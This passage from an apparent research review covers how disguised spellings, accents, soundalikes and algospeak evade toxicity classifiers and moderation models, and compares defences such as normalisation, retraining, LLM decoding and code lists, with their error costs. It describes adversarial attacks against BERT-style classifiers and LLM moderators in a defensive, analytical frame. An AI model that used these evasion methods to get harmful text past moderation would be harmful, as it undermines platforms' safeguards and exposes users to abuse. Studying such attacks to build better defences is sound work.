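| ANTHRO (human-written spellings) | 84% | 77% | 82% | 80% |

A few lines of code that turn each accented letter back into its one plain letter reduced VIPER from the strongest attack to one of the weakest, because VIPER only adds accents. The code hardly weakened human-written spellings, because people don't follow a single rule that a program could reverse.

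Spelling correctors do badly here. They learn from fixed lists of common misspellings or from random typos, and they usually assume that a misspelling is only an edit or two from the right word. Repeating a letter enough times puts a word outside that range. The attack also tries many spellings of each word and needs only one that the corrector misses, so a corrector that fixes most of them can still fail.

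An earlier experiment shows how well normalisation can work under favourable conditions. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) made 1,000 disguised versions of each of 24 toxic comments at two levels of severity. At the milder level, Perspective's average score fell below about 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments. A filter that searched for disguised forms of known toxic words brought the average back to within 0.03 of the original score for all but three.

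But the filter needs a list of words to look for, and Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano drew theirs from the same 24 comments, whereas a platform wouldn't know those words in advance. The filter also nearly doubled the processing time, which matters to a service that checks millions of comments.

A platform can also defend against attacks that search for weaknesses by withholding its classifier's scores. In the tests on commercial moderation described earlier, attacks were much less successful when the attacker had to practise on a local imitation of the classifier. Withholding scores doesn't help against community vocabulary, because the people who use it never had the scores.

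### Retraining on spellings that people use

Defenders can collect the respellings people write, just as attackers can. Le and colleagues gathered them from 34 million news comments that ANTHRO had not used, and trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of original and respelled texts. They also built a classifier that reads only ANTHRO's sound code for each word.

ANTHRO's average success rate, 75% against ordinary BERT, fell to 35% against the retrained classifier and 10% against the one that reads sounds.

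The second classifier, which relies on sound, defended very well against disguises that preserve a word's sound, but it lost its advantage when the attack could also use TextBugger's artificial typos, which often change that sound. This combined attack succeeded against it 86% of the time on toxic comments, compared with 72% against the retrained classifier.

Le and colleagues also ran the retrained classifier on the randomly respelled toxic comments that had lowered Perspective's score, and its results stayed fairly steady. They reported that it outperformed Perspective by 3% to 14%. The test slightly favoured the retrained classifier, which had been trained on similar spellings, while Perspective, as far as anyone outside Google knows, had not. Because all the comments were toxic, the result doesn't show how many harmless ones the retrained classifier would flag.

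### Decoding algospeak with language models

Training on spellings doesn't help with "accountant", which is spelled correctly, but a language model might decode it from its training data or from the rest of the sentence. In 2024, Fillies and Paschke tested GPT-4 on the algospeak terms collected from TikTok two years earlier. It decoded 79.4% of them without context, including every abbreviation and paraphrase, all 17 unfamiliar spellings such as "auti$m", and five of the seven repurposed words. It did worse on emoji (60%) and on new spellings that were themselves words, such as "corn" for "porn" (three of five). When the researchers added an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had missed, it decoded 13 of them, which brought the total to 98.5%. It still missed "swimmer", the anti-vaccine code for a vaccinated person.

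These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and even then they overstated GPT-4's ability. The researchers told GPT-4 in each prompt that the word was disguised and what kind of disguise to expect, and they had adjusted the prompts until it got more than half of each kind right. The news had also covered many of the terms in 2022, so GPT-4's training data may have included the explanations. Fillies and Paschke suspected that it would do worse on newer terms.

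A moderation system has a harder job than GPT-4 had in this test, because nobody tells it which word is the code.

### Newer models and Chinese disguises

The best recent tests of this harder job are in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation and soundalike codes are common. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 real RedNote comments, half of them offensive, in which users had replaced words with soundalikes. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, detected 54% of the offensive comments, and GPT-4o detected 44%.

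Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it worse, at 37%. One comment reads literally as "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o started from the literal reading, and more reasoning didn't help. It checked the sentence for insults and soundalikes, then judged it harmless.

Giving GPT-4o the pronunciation of each comment in Latin letters raised its share from 44% to 50% and added three false alarms among the 250 harmless comments. This is a form of normalisation, and it helps for the same reason that ANTHRO's sound codes do. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) goes further by combining a network of soundalike characters with a list of toxic words, but its main results exclude disguises made with emoji.

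All of those models are old. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese characters that had been broken into their visible parts or rebuilt from similar-looking symbols in other scripts. Two people shown the altered characters without context identified 99% of them.

When the texts were disguised, the models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the others. Nearly a quarter of the decisions that had been right on the original text became wrong. Warning the models that the text might contain disguised characters barely helped, and giving them the text as ordinary characters raised the share of right decisions that stayed right by only about a point.

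These disguises follow fixed rules, so a specialised program could undo many of them, much as it can remove VIPER's accents. The result shows that strong general-purpose models don't reliably undo them on their own, but it doesn't measure how well those models understand a word that a community has agreed to give a new meaning.

### Why lists of codes go out of date

The difference between the two kinds of disguise can be put in terms of a function. If an attack applies a known transformation T to a text x, the defender can look for a normaliser N such that

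N(T(x)) = x

N can handle accents with a table that maps accented letters to plain ones. A table can't handle "accountant", because N should leave the word alone in a post about tax but change it to "sex worker" in some TikTok posts. The defender has to estimate how likely the coded meaning is in each post, and can learn this only from how people use the word.

A list of known codes is the simplest substitute and works best for codes that have already spread. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Google Maps reviews in which Chinese speakers disguise criticism of restaurants and other businesses. The title phrase is an English translation of two Chinese syllables that sound like "not tasty" said quickly. Of 184 different coded expressions, 111 appeared only once. A list compiled from old reviews would miss new expressions like these, and the researchers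 acknowledge that their own search, which used a growing dictionary of codes, probably missed some too.

They also point out that popular codes hide less, so a code common enough to make the list may already be much less useful to its users.

Some codes last long enough for a word list to be useful. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai and found 13 types of coded expression with stable meanings, though some make sense only with the picture. The study still recommends updating word lists continuously. *IYKYK* (2025), which tries to decode extremist jargon using language models, describes that jargon as specialised, often subtle and quick to change.

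### What a wrong decision costs

A classifier that recognises codes fairly well can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags, because coded texts are rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews and found codes in 19 of them, or 0.35%. In a collection where codes were much more common, DeepSeek-V3.2, the most balanced model they tested, found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. If that test used the whole collection, the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews.

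Of 100,000 ordinary reviews, about 350 would contain a code. At the same error rates, it would find about 280 of them but also flag about 3,100 reviews without a code, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The real figure might be better, since some of the uncoded reviews in the collection were included because they contained a suspicious-looking string. But if the platform removed every flagged review, even most of the correctly flagged ones would be removed wrongly, because warning people about bad food breaks no rule.

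Strange spelling is generally a poor sign of harm. Guo and colleagues found that the harmless soundalikes on RedNote mostly came from wordplay and typing errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that disguising only the unimportant words still increased wrongful flags by 4.8 points, and they warn platforms against blocking text just because it looks unusual. Such a policy would block dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography.

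Classifiers also make mistakes on familiar words. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano quote an earlier finding that Perspective scored "It's stupid and wrong" at 89% for toxicity and "It's not stupid and wrong" at 83%.

AI-text detectors risk wrongly flagging people whose natural style resembles a machine's. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports that a RoBERTa detector labelled 76.3% of formal human writing as machine-written. A school that retrained such a detector to catch more disguised essays would need to check how the retraining changed that error rate before using it.

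There is little public information on how platforms handle coded language, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from what disappears. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed far-right audio trends on TikTok and found that few hateful videos or accounts disappeared, even when the hate was explicit. It suggests that TikTok relies heavily on users to report posts. User reports could help with coded language, since a person who understands a code can report it before any classifier has learned it. But in a closed group, the people who understand the code often approve of the message and so may not report it.

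Fillies and Paschke argue for classifiers that take context into account, partly because some people use algospeak for legitimate reasons. A sex educator wouldn't need to write "seggs" if her posts stayed up. Blocking "seggs" would remove her posts along with the ones that break the rules, and users would probably switch to another spelling, as they did when Instagram banned hashtags.
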